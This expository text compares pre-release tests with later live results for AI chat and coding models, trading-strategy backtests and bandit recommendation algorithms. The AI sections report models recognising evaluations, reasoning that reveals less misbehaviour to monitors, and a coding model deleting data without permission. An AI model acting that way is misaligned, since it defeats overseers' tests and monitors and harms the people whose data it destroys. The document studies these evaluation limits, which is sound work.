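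Replaying recorded conversations may miss harm that builds up over many messages. A model may agree with a user's delusion a little more in each reply, and each reply may look acceptable by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes separate mental-health tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes, and explains that such tests can find problems that emerge only over long exchanges.

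Williams and colleagues reply that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures, so this evidence is hard to judge. Their breakdown of the error supports them better. GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its earlier replies and its users' reactions to them, while the conversations recorded with GPT-5.2 do not. Any effect of those earlier replies on the rate of misbehaviour is therefore part of the prefix shift, which stayed within a factor of about 2.5. This answers the objection for behaviours that a grader can recognise in a single reply, but not for harm that is visible only in the conversation as a whole, because the graders labelled only the last reply.

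Tests with simulated users can mispredict too. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated users designed to be difficult. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on the update, gives it a score of 0.901 for safe replies about self-harm, down from 0.967 for the model it was replacing. Experiments on live users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have been too unlike real ones, or the live experiments may have included too few conversations about self-harm.

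### When the model recognises a test

A test also predicts a model's behavior less accurately if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that refuses a dangerous request only because it suspects it is being tested will look safer in the test than it is in use.

Models are much less likely to recognise a test built from recorded conversations than one built from invented tasks. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own work came from a test or from real use. In each group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.4 per cent of live conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. The researchers also searched the model's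 written reasoning for remarks about being tested and thoughts about how it would be graded or overseen. On all three measures, the rate in replay was within a factor of 2.6 of the live rate.

That result came from a chat product and a model released in December 2025. Replays of coding work with newer models are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks set by OpenAI's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work. Several models had produced the original work, so some of the difference may come from Astra's habits rather than flaws in the replay. OpenAI also found that the models reasoned specifically about grading or oversight at almost the same rate in real and replayed work.

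Some of the cues are accidents that also occur in real use. One reply in the online discussion of the summary by Williams and colleagues mentions tools that return errors and files that have changed since the model last read them.

In this replay, monitors flagged 53 per cent fewer serious cases of misbehaviour for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain the reduction. When it removed every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, the reduction was about 57 per cent, so voiced suspicion does not explain it. The check could not detect unvoiced suspicion. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Monitors rely on that reasoning to detect deception, so some of the reduction could reflect missed cases. Comparing the forecast with live use would not expose this error,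 because the same monitors would miss similar cases there.

### Replaying work that uses tools, and replaying public data

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as opening files or running programs, and each result depends on the state of other systems at that moment. Engineers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might do the damage they are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

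OpenAI tested the realism on roughly 120,000 coding sessions by its staff, showing a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asking which was real. The judge picked the simulation 11.6 per cent of the time with none of these aids and 49.5 per cent of the time with all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. With a newer judge, the figure was lower, at 42 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's July report and 42.6 per cent for Astra. A convincing simulation can still produce inaccurate rates of misbehaviour, but when GPT-5.4 continued its own recorded sessions, OpenAI found rates that just about matched the real ones within the margin of error.

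Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9 per cent of the time. An outside auditor could use such forecasts to spot a large deterioration, but could estimate a rate only roughly.

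### Forecasts published since the study

OpenAI now publishes replay forecasts with its major models but has publicly scored few of them. In April 2026, it called its GPT-5.5 forecasts experimental and warned that they were sometimes significantly biased. In July, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40 per cent more sexual content. It did not score the GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much since April for a fair comparison, but it promised to make such scoring a priority.

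The April report predicted harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies. The July report predicted 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet did not list harassment among the behaviours expected to change significantly. The July simulation should have detected a sixfold difference between the models, so most of the drop probably comes from a change in how OpenAI measured harassment. A team that wants to score its forecasts has to keep the old graders and simulation running until the live results are in, even if it has built better ones.

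The closest thing to a later success comes from coding work inside OpenAI, where replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI says monitoring showed increases "of similar magnitude" when staff began using the model, but it gives no figures for the comparison. The Astra report makes a new forecast for internal coding work but does not assess the accuracy of this one.

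### What happens to the forecast if the model learns

None of the models in the study changed its parameters through use between the forecast and the measurement. ChatGPT can store memories about individual users, but Williams and colleagues do not report the effect of these memories separately. They measured GPT-5.4's live behaviour only from 7 to 21 days after release. Even for a model that learned from every conversation, measurements that early would mostly reflect the release gap, and a good score would be weak evidence about its behaviour six months later.

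Stopping after one reply is also a more serious limit when the model learns. With a frozen model, the missing user reaction matters only if it affects later replies in the same conversation, but CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, trains on programmers' reactions. A replay can show that CodeBot would suggest a certain piece of insecure code, but not whether programmers would accept it, and so not whether CodeBot would suggest it more often the next day. Replaying a million more conversations would measure the released snapshot's behavior more precisely, but wouldn't show how the update rule would change the model in response to programmers' reactions.

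The study's weekly rates also varied considerably within a deployment even though no model was learning from its users, so a rise in CodeBot's live rate would not by itself show drift. Its engineers would still need to compare the live model with a saved checkpoint, running both with the same instructions.

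## Judging a trading strategy from its backtest

Researchers have compared tests with later results for far more trading strategies than for language models. Banks and fund managers have used simulated past profits to market thousands of strategies, and several studies have tracked large groups of them after launch. Most of these strategies follow fixed rules, so they count as frozen models, and any shortfall after launch is a release gap.

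### From a backtest to real orders

Suppose a fund wants to test a rule of buying the shares that fell most over the past week and selling them a week later. In a backtest, its engineers work out which shares the fund would have bought in each past week, assume it traded at the recorded prices, and subtract estimated costs. They must use only information that traders had at the time. If they leave out companies that later went bankrupt, for example, the backtest will include only falling shares whose companies survived, and it will overstate the profit.

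Paper trading is the counterpart of a shadow test. The rule runs on live prices and records the orders it would have sent, but sends none. Engineers can see whether prices arrive in time and whether the program crashes, and the rule cannot use future prices by mistake. But they have to guess which orders other traders would have accepted. Other traders are most willing to accept an offer to buy at £10 when the price is about to fall below £10. A simulator that treats every such offer as accepted therefore counts good trades that the fund would have missed.

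Trading with a small amount of capital is the counterpart of a canary release. The fund sends real orders and finds out which ones go through and what they cost. But small orders barely move prices, so the fund doesn't learn what happens when it trades at full size.

### The Sharpe ratio

Traders usually compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of cash, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return:

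S = (average return − return on cash) / standard deviation

A strategy that beats cash by 6 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6. All Sharpe ratios here are annual.

A measured Sharpe ratio is imprecise over short periods. For a strategy whose true ratio is near zero, the standard error over T years is about 1/√T, which is 0.45 for five years and 2 for three months. A fund that trades a small sum for three months will probably notice crashes and wrong orders, but it can't tell a strategy with a true ratio of 1 from a worthless one. A ratio of 1 is two standard errors above zero only after about four years. In the earlier canary example, two hours were enough to detect a doubling of the web service's error rate. Few funds can wait four years, so they rely heavily on backtests.

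### How strategies did after their backtests

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, studied 888 strategies people wrote on Quantopian, a website for building and testing trading algorithms. Each strategy had at least six months of "out-of-sample" results, which were simulated on prices from after the backtest period, so they don't show what anyone earned.

Wiecki and colleagues found that a backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variance in a strategy's later performance (a correlation below 0.16). A machine-learning model that used many features of each backtest, including its volatility and largest loss, explained 17 per cent of the variance for strategies it had not been trained on (a correlation of about 0.41). The more backtests an author had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest.

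However, no predictor could have explained all the variation in six-month results, because a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 1, even knowing every true ratio exactly would have explained only about a third of the variation. Compared with that maximum, 17 per cent is quite good, but 2.5 per cent is still very poor.

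Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez compared the backtests of 215 strategies promoted by investment banks with their live performance, measured by the bank's published index of each strategy after its launch date. The average backtest covered 10.7 years and the average live period 4.6 years. According to Alpha Architect's summary of the study, *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016), the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, and the median fall was 73 per cent. The fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. The banks generally could not change the rules after launch, which helps to rule out later tinkering, but the index does not show what investors earned.

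LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that only 18 of the 215 strategies matched or beat their backtests, and 65 had negative live ratios. Those 65 may not have been the worst strategies, because if every strategy had a true ratio of 0.31, about a quarter would still show a negative result over 4.6 years by chance, compared with the 30 per cent observed. The financial crisis doesn't explain the fall. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median fall was still 62 per cent when the researchers compared only the three years before and after each launch.

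*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026), a preprint, is the largest and most recent of these studies of bank products. It covers 1,726 strategies that ten institutions launched between 2009 and 2025, using data from Liu's employer, an asset manager. After Liu rescaled each strategy's returns to a volatility of 10 per cent a year, the average return was 4.1 per cent in the year before launch (a Sharpe ratio of 0.41) and 1.0 per cent in the year after (0.10). Among similar strategies launched in the same year, one with a backtest return 10 percentage points higher earned only about 1.4 points more after launch. The post-launch returns are "live" only in the sense that investors could buy the strategies. They exclude trading costs, and Liu did not know how much money was invested.

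*The Smart Beta Mirage* (Huang, Song and Xiang, 2024) studies stock-market indexes that weight companies by a rule other than their size, and the exchange-traded funds that follow them. The indexes beat the return expected from their exposure to the market by 2.77 per cent a year before the funds were listed, and fell short of it by 0.44 per cent a year afterwards. Huang and colleagues found a slightly larger decline when they used the returns of the funds themselves, which investors could actually earn.

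Backtests appear to predict risk better than return. In Liu's sample, volatility was higher after launch for 49 per cent of strategies, about as expected if the backtests were right on average. The largest loss from a peak was worse for 54 per cent. Liu concludes that risk generally worsens after launch, but the results for three of the five risk measures were indistinguishable from chance, and one of the other two, the Sortino ratio, also includes return.

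A collection of backtests can be useful even if the forecast for one strategy is poor. *Out of Sample Alphas* (Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden, 2025) finds that, on later data, investors can still earn more than the return expected from their market exposure by combining many strategies and using shrinkage, which pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values. Investors who do this don't need to identify the best strategy.

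### Choosing the luckiest of many strategies

A strategy can look good because its designers tried many versions and kept the best. Suppose they test 100 independent strategies over five years, all with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Each measured ratio has a standard error of about 0.45. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured ratio will be about 1.1.

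The table gives the expected best result for other numbers of trials. The last column shows how long the backtest would have to be to keep the expected ratio of the best worthless strategy at or below 1.

| Worthless strategies tried | Best ratio over 5 years | Best ratio over 20 years | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 10.5 |

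A longer price history reduces the risk of overfitting, but computers can test new variations of a strategy much faster than new market data accumulates. In *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) showed the problem by fitting a strategy to randomly generated prices. The strategy that performed best on one random series mostly did badly on another.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the selection needed to explain the results of Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez. Over a 10.7-year backtest, the standard error is about 0.3. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.31 would have to score nearly three standard errors too high to reach 1.20 in the backtest by luck alone. The best of 300 independent versions would be expected to have about that much luck. A computer search could easily try 300 versions, but similar versions tend to succeed and fail together,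 so it would take more than 300 of them to have the same effect.

Huang and colleagues found more direct evidence of selection in the index funds they studied. Performance fell further after listing when the fund's sponsor had more control over how the index was built, and when the index combined several investment themes, which gives designers more choices to try. It fell much less for indexes that several funds followed. These patterns are all consistent with sponsors searching for flattering backtests, but they don't prove that any particular sponsor did.

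Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio is a correction for this kind of luck. It starts with the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies should reach:

S₀ = σ × [(1 − γ) z(1 − 1/N) + γ z(1 − 1/(eN))]

Here, σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 100 trials over five years, with σ at 0.45, S₀ is 1.13. The next step is to see how far the chosen strategy's ratio S exceeds that:

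deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(S − S₀) / standard error of S]

Φ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The standard error allows for returns that don't follow a normal distribution, such as frequent small gains with an occasional huge loss.

Suppose the best of the 100 strategies has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5. That is more than three standard errors above zero, which would look like very strong evidence if the strategy were tested by itself. But its deflated Sharpe ratio is only about 0.8, below the usual threshold of 0.95. To reach that threshold, it would need a measured Sharpe ratio of nearly 1.9. This is a strict test, because the best of 100 worthless strategies would reach 1.5 only about 4 per cent of the time. A fund that uses it will reject some good strategies as well as lucky ones.

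The correction is accurate only if the count of trials is accurate. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) observes that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried. Even an honest count may leave out ideas that a designer dropped after a quick look at a chart, or avoided because others had already tried them on the same data. Investors who see only the winning backtest therefore cannot calculate the correction properly.

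A fund with a full record of its trials can also use the method in *The probability of backtest overfitting* by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues. The fund divides the history into blocks, picks the strategy that did best on half of them and checks how it ranks on the other half. It repeats this for every way of dividing the blocks into halves. If the winner often ranks below the median on the other half, the fund is mostly picking strategies that were lucky. Neither method can correct for costs the backtest left out or for changes in the market after it ends.

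### Costs and the strategy's own effect on prices

Trading costs explain little of the falls described above, although Advisor Perspectives (2017) lists neglecting them, alongside overfitting, as a common reason backtests overstate returns. Liu's returns exclude trading costs both before and after launch. Huang and colleagues also use index returns on both sides of their comparison, so the cost of running a fund can't cause the fall they measure. Costs would reduce an investor's returns further.

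Some costs are easy to estimate from past data, such as commissions and the difference between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell. Market impact, the change in price that a trader's own orders cause, is harder because recorded prices do not include it. A common rule of thumb is:

impact ≈ daily volatility × √(size of order / daily trading volume)

If a share has a daily volatility of 2 per cent, an order for 0.01 per cent of its daily volume will move the price by about 0.02 per cent, and an order for 1 per cent of the volume will move it by about 0.2 per cent. A strategy expected to earn 0.1 per cent on each trade before impact would therefore make money in a small-capital test and lose money at full size, even if the test measured its small trades perfectly. Before committing all its capital, a fund can increase its orders in steps and measure the impact at each step.

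### Changing markets and competitors

A fixed strategy can also fail because its good years do not return. Liu sorted strategies by how well their type, such as momentum, had done in the year before launch, compared with its long-run average. Strategies launched after the weakest years earned about 0.8 percentage points more in their first year than in the year before. Those launched after years in the top two fifths earned about 3.5 to 4.5 points less. Some of this drop would be expected anyway, since an unusually good year is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

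Liu concludes that backtests mostly reflect good conditions for a whole type of strategy. Liu's evidence is that the link between backtested and live returns weakens by about 75 per cent when live returns are measured relative to those of similar strategies. This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because Liu rescaled the original returns to 10 per cent volatility but not the relative returns. For a strategy with low volatility, that alone would make the link look weaker. When Liu kept the original returns and controlled for the benchmark's return, the link hardly changed.

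Liu also suggests lowering a strategy's expected return by 5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which strategies of its type have beaten their long-run average. That seems too much. In a normal distribution, the averages of the top and bottom fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the rule implies a difference of 14 points between them, but Liu observed about 5. Investors can reasonably be more sceptical of a strategy launched after a boom, but they should not use this formula to decide by how much.

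Competitors can remove a real profit by copying the strategy. The best-known evidence is *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016), which covers 97 measures that academic papers had used to predict differences in returns between shares. Portfolios built on these measures earned 26 per cent less after the original study's sample ended, and 58 per cent less after publication. These are returns on simulated portfolios, not the profits of investors who used the papers.

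The period between the end of the study's data and its publication helps to separate the causes, because returns that came from luck should already fall then, before most investors have heard of the strategy. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26 per cent fall in that period as an upper limit on the effect of selection, and attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points after publication to investors trading on the research. They also find that returns stayed higher for portfolios of shares that are risky or hard to trade, which supports this explanation because copying a strategy costs more with such shares.

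Copying seems less important for the products sold to investors. Liu found that the number of similar strategies launched in the same year had no effect on average, though this number only roughly measures how much money was competing. Huang and colleagues found no sign that larger funds suffered more, and the decline remained after they adjusted for academic publication and for changes in the returns of each investment theme. Selection best explains the evidence from the index funds they studied. Copying may matter more for a newly published academic strategy.

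### Walk-forward testing

Many funds refit their strategies regularly, so the model that trades in December may differ from the one that traded in January. An ordinary backtest of January's model is weak evidence of how December's will perform. In a walk-forward test, engineers repeat the refitting at each past date, using only the data available by then.

For example, engineers could fit a model on data from 2015 to 2019 and record its simulated trades in 2020. They would then refit it on 2016 to 2020, record its trades in 2021, and continue this way through 2025. The combined record would cover six years of trades made by six different models, so it would test the update rule, including how much history the rule uses and how often it refits the model. The newest model, fitted on 2021 to 2025, would not yet have been tested on unseen data.

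The backtest has to follow the same schedule as live trading. If the fund will refit every night and needs two hours to do it, the test should refit every night and wait two hours before trading on the new fit. The test should also include any automatic checks that can reject a new fit, because they are part of the update rule.

Walk-forward testing doesn't prevent selection bias. If engineers try 100 combinations of history length and refitting schedule and keep the best, they have again chosen the luckiest of 100 trials, and the deflated Sharpe ratio still applies. They also have only one market history to test on, so a rule that did well from 2020 to 2025 may fail in a long, slow decline if those years did not contain one.

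Prices in a walk-forward test also never respond to the strategy. Suppose the fund's model has learned that shares which rise sharply in the morning tend to fall back by the evening. The fund then starts a separate programme of large morning purchases, which pushes a share from £10.00 to £10.05. The price returns to £10.00 once the buying stops. At the next refit, the data include this reversal as further evidence of the pattern, although the fund caused it. The strategy may then bet more heavily on such reversals, including ones that would not happen without the fund's purchases.

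A walk-forward test leaves out the effect of the strategy's own trades on prices. Engineers can deduct an estimated impact from the profit on each simulated trade, but the recorded prices that follow stay the same, and so do the data for the next refit. The test can therefore show how an update rule responds to past markets but not how it responds to the effects of its own trading. The same problem arises outside finance when a prediction changes what it predicts.

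### What European rules require

The European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, sets testing rules for investment firms that use trading algorithms. Britain kept a version after leaving the EU. The rules are meant to prevent disorderly markets, so an algorithm can pass every required test and still lose money.

Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must check that the algorithm behaves as intended, complies with the trading venue's rules and keeps working in stressed markets. It must run most of these tests in an environment separate from its live systems. It must also test that the algorithm communicates correctly with the venue's systems. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release.

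The rules on controlled deployment resemble those for a canary release. Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must limit how many financial instruments it may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build, and the number of venues it may use. Firms must also be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Limits that work can contain an accident like Knight Capital's, but they do not make the earlier test more accurate.

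The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the British regulator's copy of the rules, requires a test method and authorisation again before any "substantial update". Firms must test further after substantial changes to the trading system or its access to a venue. Someone chosen by senior management must also review any material change to the live trading environment before it is made. Firms must review and validate their algorithms every year and stress-test their systems as part of that review.

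The rules set no numerical threshold for a substantial update. This causes little trouble when a programmer rewrites part of an algorithm, because the firm knows about the change and can judge its size. But a strategy that refits itself every night may change only slightly each time and still trade very differently after six months. The firm can compare the strategy's orders with those of the last version it tested, as well as the previous night's, and decide in advance how large a difference will count as substantial.

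## Testing a learning algorithm on recorded choices and outcomes

A walk-forward test can calculate what any small trade would have earned, because the price of every share is on record. But a news recommendation website's records show only whether a visitor clicked on the story shown, not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. Engineers who test a new recommendation algorithm on these records therefore know the outcomes of only some of its choices. If the algorithm learns from clicks, each missing outcome also affects what it would have chosen next.

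### The contextual bandit

Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, whose payouts a gambler can discover only by playing. On each visit, the algorithm receives a context, which is what the site knows about the visitor, such as age and gender. It chooses one of K articles, receives a reward of 1 for a click or 0 for no click, and updates its estimates before the next visit. In the standard version, a choice affects only the reward for that visit, not who visits next or what they like.

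An algorithm that always shows the article with the best record so far may never discover that a newer one is better, so a learning algorithm has to use some visits to try other articles. An "ε-greedy" algorithm shows a random article on a fixed share of visits. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, picks the article with the highest plausible click rate, which favours articles it has rarely shown. LinUCB does the same with estimates that depend on the visitor. All three are continually learning models, because one visitor's click can change what the next visitor sees.

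Engineers want to predict the average click rate over the algorithm's first T visits, accounting for the clicks it loses while exploring. The expected average depends on T for a learning algorithm, whereas a fixed rule in a stable environment has the same expected average for every T.

### Log-matching replay

Engineers could build a simulator from the site's records and run the algorithm in it, but *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) warns that errors in the simulator would bias the result. Log-matching replay uses only real clicks. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, set out the method in detail at Yahoo. The site first has to show random articles to a small group of visitors, giving each of the K articles the same chance. Engineers then go through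 the log of those visits:

1. They start the algorithm with an empty history and give it the context from the first record.
2. The algorithm chooses an article.
3. If the visitor saw that article, the engineers count the visit and any click, and let the algorithm learn from the outcome.
4. If the visitor saw a different article, they discard the record and leave the algorithm exactly as it was.
5. They repeat this for every record, then divide the clicks they counted by the visits they counted.

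The estimate is unbiased because the site chose each recorded article at random, regardless of the visitor or what the new algorithm would choose. Every record therefore has a 1/K chance of matching the algorithm's choice, so the matched visitors are a random sample of all visitors, and each of their clicks is a real reaction to an article the algorithm chose. Each possible outcome of the first matched visit is as likely as it would be on the algorithm's first live visit. If this holds for the first t matched visits, the algorithm will have learned the same things with the same probabilities, so it also holds for visit t + 1. By induction, every possible history is as likely in the replay as in live use. This argument assumes that visitors arrive independently and that their tastes stay the same throughout the log.

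An unbiased estimate is right on average over many logs, but an estimate from a single log may be far off. Li and colleagues give an extreme example with two articles, one that everybody clicks on and one that nobody does. An algorithm picks one of them according to a random feature of the first visitor and shows it forever. Its expected click rate is 50 per cent, but any replay gives either 0 or 100 per cent, however long the log is. Estimates for more sensible algorithms vary much less. When the Yahoo researchers ran three learners 100 times each on random halves of a log of four million visits, the standard deviation of the estimated click rate was at most about 2.4 per cent of its mean.

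### How replay compared with live results at Yahoo

The live comparison used a panel on Yahoo's front page that featured one story from a pool of about 20. The researchers began with a fixed schedule, the list of stories that Yahoo's live system had featured in each five-minute period over ten days in November 2009. They replayed it on a log of about 40 million events from visitors who had seen randomly chosen stories. The estimated click rates were very close to the live ones for individual stories and for each day.

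A fair comparison required counting a user's repeated views of the same story as one visit. The live system kept a winning story in place for a while, so users saw it several times and were probably less likely to click with each view. Users in the random group usually saw a different story on each visit.

The researchers then tested learning algorithms. They could not compare replayed and live click rates directly, because Yahoo's business rules sometimes forced a story onto the live page and the log did not record when. Instead, for each day, they divided each learner's replayed click rate by its live rate. If this ratio is the same for two learners, replay will rank them correctly even if it overestimates both click rates.

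The first comparison paired a learner that estimated each story's overall popularity with one that estimated it separately for 18 groups of users. Over 16 days, the line relating their ratios had a slope of 1.019, close to the ideal of 1. For the first learner and a more personalised one, the slope over 18 days in 2010 was 1.113. Replay may therefore have favoured one of these two by roughly 11 per cent, which could reverse a close ranking. Li and colleagues attributed the differences to the business rules and to technical causes such as delays in updating the models.

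These results are good evidence that replay can compare learners, but the live learners did not learn from their own choices. Yahoo updated them with clicks from the random group, which also supplied the replay log. The comparison therefore leaves out an important part of continual learning, which is that a model's choices determine what data it learns from next.

### Why replay stops too early

A log of T visits contains only about T/K matches, so replay measures how the learner performs over its first T/K visits. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014) point out in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* that this can badly mislead engineers who want to know how it performs over T visits.

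Suppose a site has a log of 1,000,000 visits and 20 articles to choose from. Replay will run each learner for about 50,000 visits. One learner is fast and gets clicks on a constant 5 per cent of visits. A slower one has a click rate after t visits of:

6 − 2 × exp(−t / 50,000) per cent

It starts at 4 per cent and approaches 6. Its average over the first N visits is:

6 − 2 × (50,000 / N) × [1 − exp(−N / 50,000)] per cent

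The slow learner's average click rate is 4.7 per cent over 50,000 visits and 5.9 per cent over 1,000,000. The fast learner therefore scores higher in replay, although over a million live visits the slow one would earn about 59,000 clicks and the fast one 50,000.

If conditions stayed the same, a longer log would solve the problem. With two million records, replay would run the slow learner for 100,000 visits and its average would be 5.1 per cent, so the engineers would pick the right learner.

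On a news site, however, a story stays active for only a few hours to two days. Suppose the site replaces all its articles after every million visits, and the slow learner has to start again each time. A log of 100 million visits would cover 100 sets of articles, but replay would still give the learner only about 50,000 visits with each set. Its average would stay at 4.7 per cent, and the longer log would only make that wrong estimate more precise. In effect, the articles change K times faster for the learner in replay than they would in live use. Nicol and colleagues think this is probably why an algorithm that ignored differences between visitors won a public contest that used replay on Yahoo data.

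Replay can also make a learner that gets worse look good. Suppose a learner's click rate starts at 6 per cent and falls towards 4 at the same speed. It will average 5.3 per cent over the 50,000 visits in the replay but 4.1 per cent over a million live visits. Engineers who used the replay to compare it with a fixed rule with a 5 per cent click rate would choose the learner, because its rate stays above 5 per cent for about the first 35,000 visits.

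### Making the log longer

Nicol and colleagues address this problem by expanding the log to K times its length through bootstrapping, which means drawing records at random and putting each one back before the next draw. In the example, engineers would draw 20 million records from the original million and replay them, giving the learner about a million matched visits. They would repeat this many times and average the results, and the spread between runs would indicate how uncertain the estimate is.

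The stretched log contains about 20 copies of each record. Once a learner's choices have settled, they will match the recorded choice in either all the copies of a record or none, so the learner may train on the same visitor 20 times and overfit to that visitor. To prevent this, Nicol and colleagues add a little random noise to the visitor's features in each copy. They found that the noise should shrink as the log grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

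They tested the method on a simulated site with ten articles, where they knew the true click rates. For LinUCB, the method's error fell much faster than ordinary replay's as the log grew, and adding noise helped most when the log was small. They also divided a Yahoo log into about 630 periods, each with a fixed set of articles. The new method estimated UCB's click rate more accurately than ordinary replay, whose estimates tended to be too low on small samples.

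The Yahoo test is weaker evidence than it looks because the "true" click rate came from replaying shuffled versions of the larger log, not from live users. UCB also ignores visitors' features, so the test can't show whether the added noise stops a personalised learner from memorising those features.

The method assumes that tastes and articles stay the same within each period that engineers resample. A long period may average away real changes, while a short one gives a noisy estimate. The mathematical guarantee covers only algorithms whose rule for choosing stays fixed, and Nicol and colleagues say they can offer no guarantee for learners in general. Stretching the log also adds no new people, so if it contains only 50 visitors of a certain kind, the learner will be given copies of those 50.

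*Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Abensur, Balashov and colleagues, 2019) describes how Outbrain, a company that recommends articles on other firms' websites, keeps every request in the replay. When the learner picks an option, engineers draw a recorded outcome at random from visits around the same time with the same context and option, so the learner gets a result from nearly every request instead of one in K. This works for contexts that recur often, such as a type of device and a screen size, but is harder with detailed profiles that few visitors share. The paper does not report how closely the results matched live use.

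Abensur and colleagues also report that clicks at Outbrain arrive several minutes after the choice, by which time the model may have made tens or hundreds of thousands of further choices. A simple replay that updates the learner after every click omits this delay, so the learner has fresher information than it would in live use. The replay should delay each outcome for as long as the live system would.

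### Using logs that were not random

Most sites show most visitors whatever they expect to work best. To use such a log, engineers need off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy (a rule for choosing) would perform from data that another policy collected. The simplest method is importance weighting. If p is the probability with which the old policy chose the recorded article a for context x, and π(a | x) is the probability with which the new policy would choose it, the estimated click rate is:

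average over all records of [reward × π(a | x) / p]

Suppose the old policy randomly showed article A to 90 per cent of visitors and article B to the other 10 per cent. Engineers want to estimate the click rate under a new policy that shows everybody B. In a log of 10,000 visits, about 1,000 visitors saw B, and 60 of them clicked. Each of those clicks counts ten times, because B appeared a tenth as often as it would under the new policy. The estimate is 600 clicks from 10,000 visits, or 6 per cent.

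The estimate becomes noisier as the new policy differs more from the old one. In this example, its standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. If the old policy had shown B to only one visitor in 1,000, the log would contain about ten visits with B, and each click would count 1,000 times. There would be a 55 per cent chance of no clicks, which would give an estimate of zero, while a single click would give 10 per cent. If the old policy never showed B, no weighting could recover its click rate. For learning algorithms, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) requires that the old policy always had some chance of choosing any article the new one might choose.

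A "doubly robust" estimate reduces the noise by using a model fitted to predict the reward for each context and article. For each record, engineers start with the model's prediction for the article the new policy would choose. If the record contains that article, they add the model's error on that record, divided by p. If the recorded probabilities are correct, the estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are poor, and better predictions make it less noisy. The gain may be small when clicks are rare, because even a good model predicts close to zero for every visit.

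Engineers can make later tests easier by planning the log. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how a firm should choose what to show now so that it can later estimate other policies accurately, including ones it has not yet thought of. Firms often have no such log. Natsubori and Ushiku (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, note that existing methods work poorly with small logs, old policies that always made the same choice, and new options. They propose adding data from elsewhere, such as other hospitals or countries, which can help only if people there respond in similar ways.

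### Weighting when the new policy learns

Importance weighting is harder to use on a learner, because each choice the learner makes depends on everything it has seen. One approach is to treat a whole run as a single choice and multiply the weights from every step. But if the recorded articles were picked at random from 20 and the learner doesn't choose randomly, the chance that its choices match ten records in a row is about one in ten trillion. Almost every run would get a weight of zero, and the rare run that matched would get a very large weight.

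Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2012), in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, avoid this by combining doubly robust estimates with a form of replay. At each record, they estimate what the learner would earn in its current state, whether or not its choice matches. They then add the record to the learner's history with probability:

c × π(a | x, history) / p

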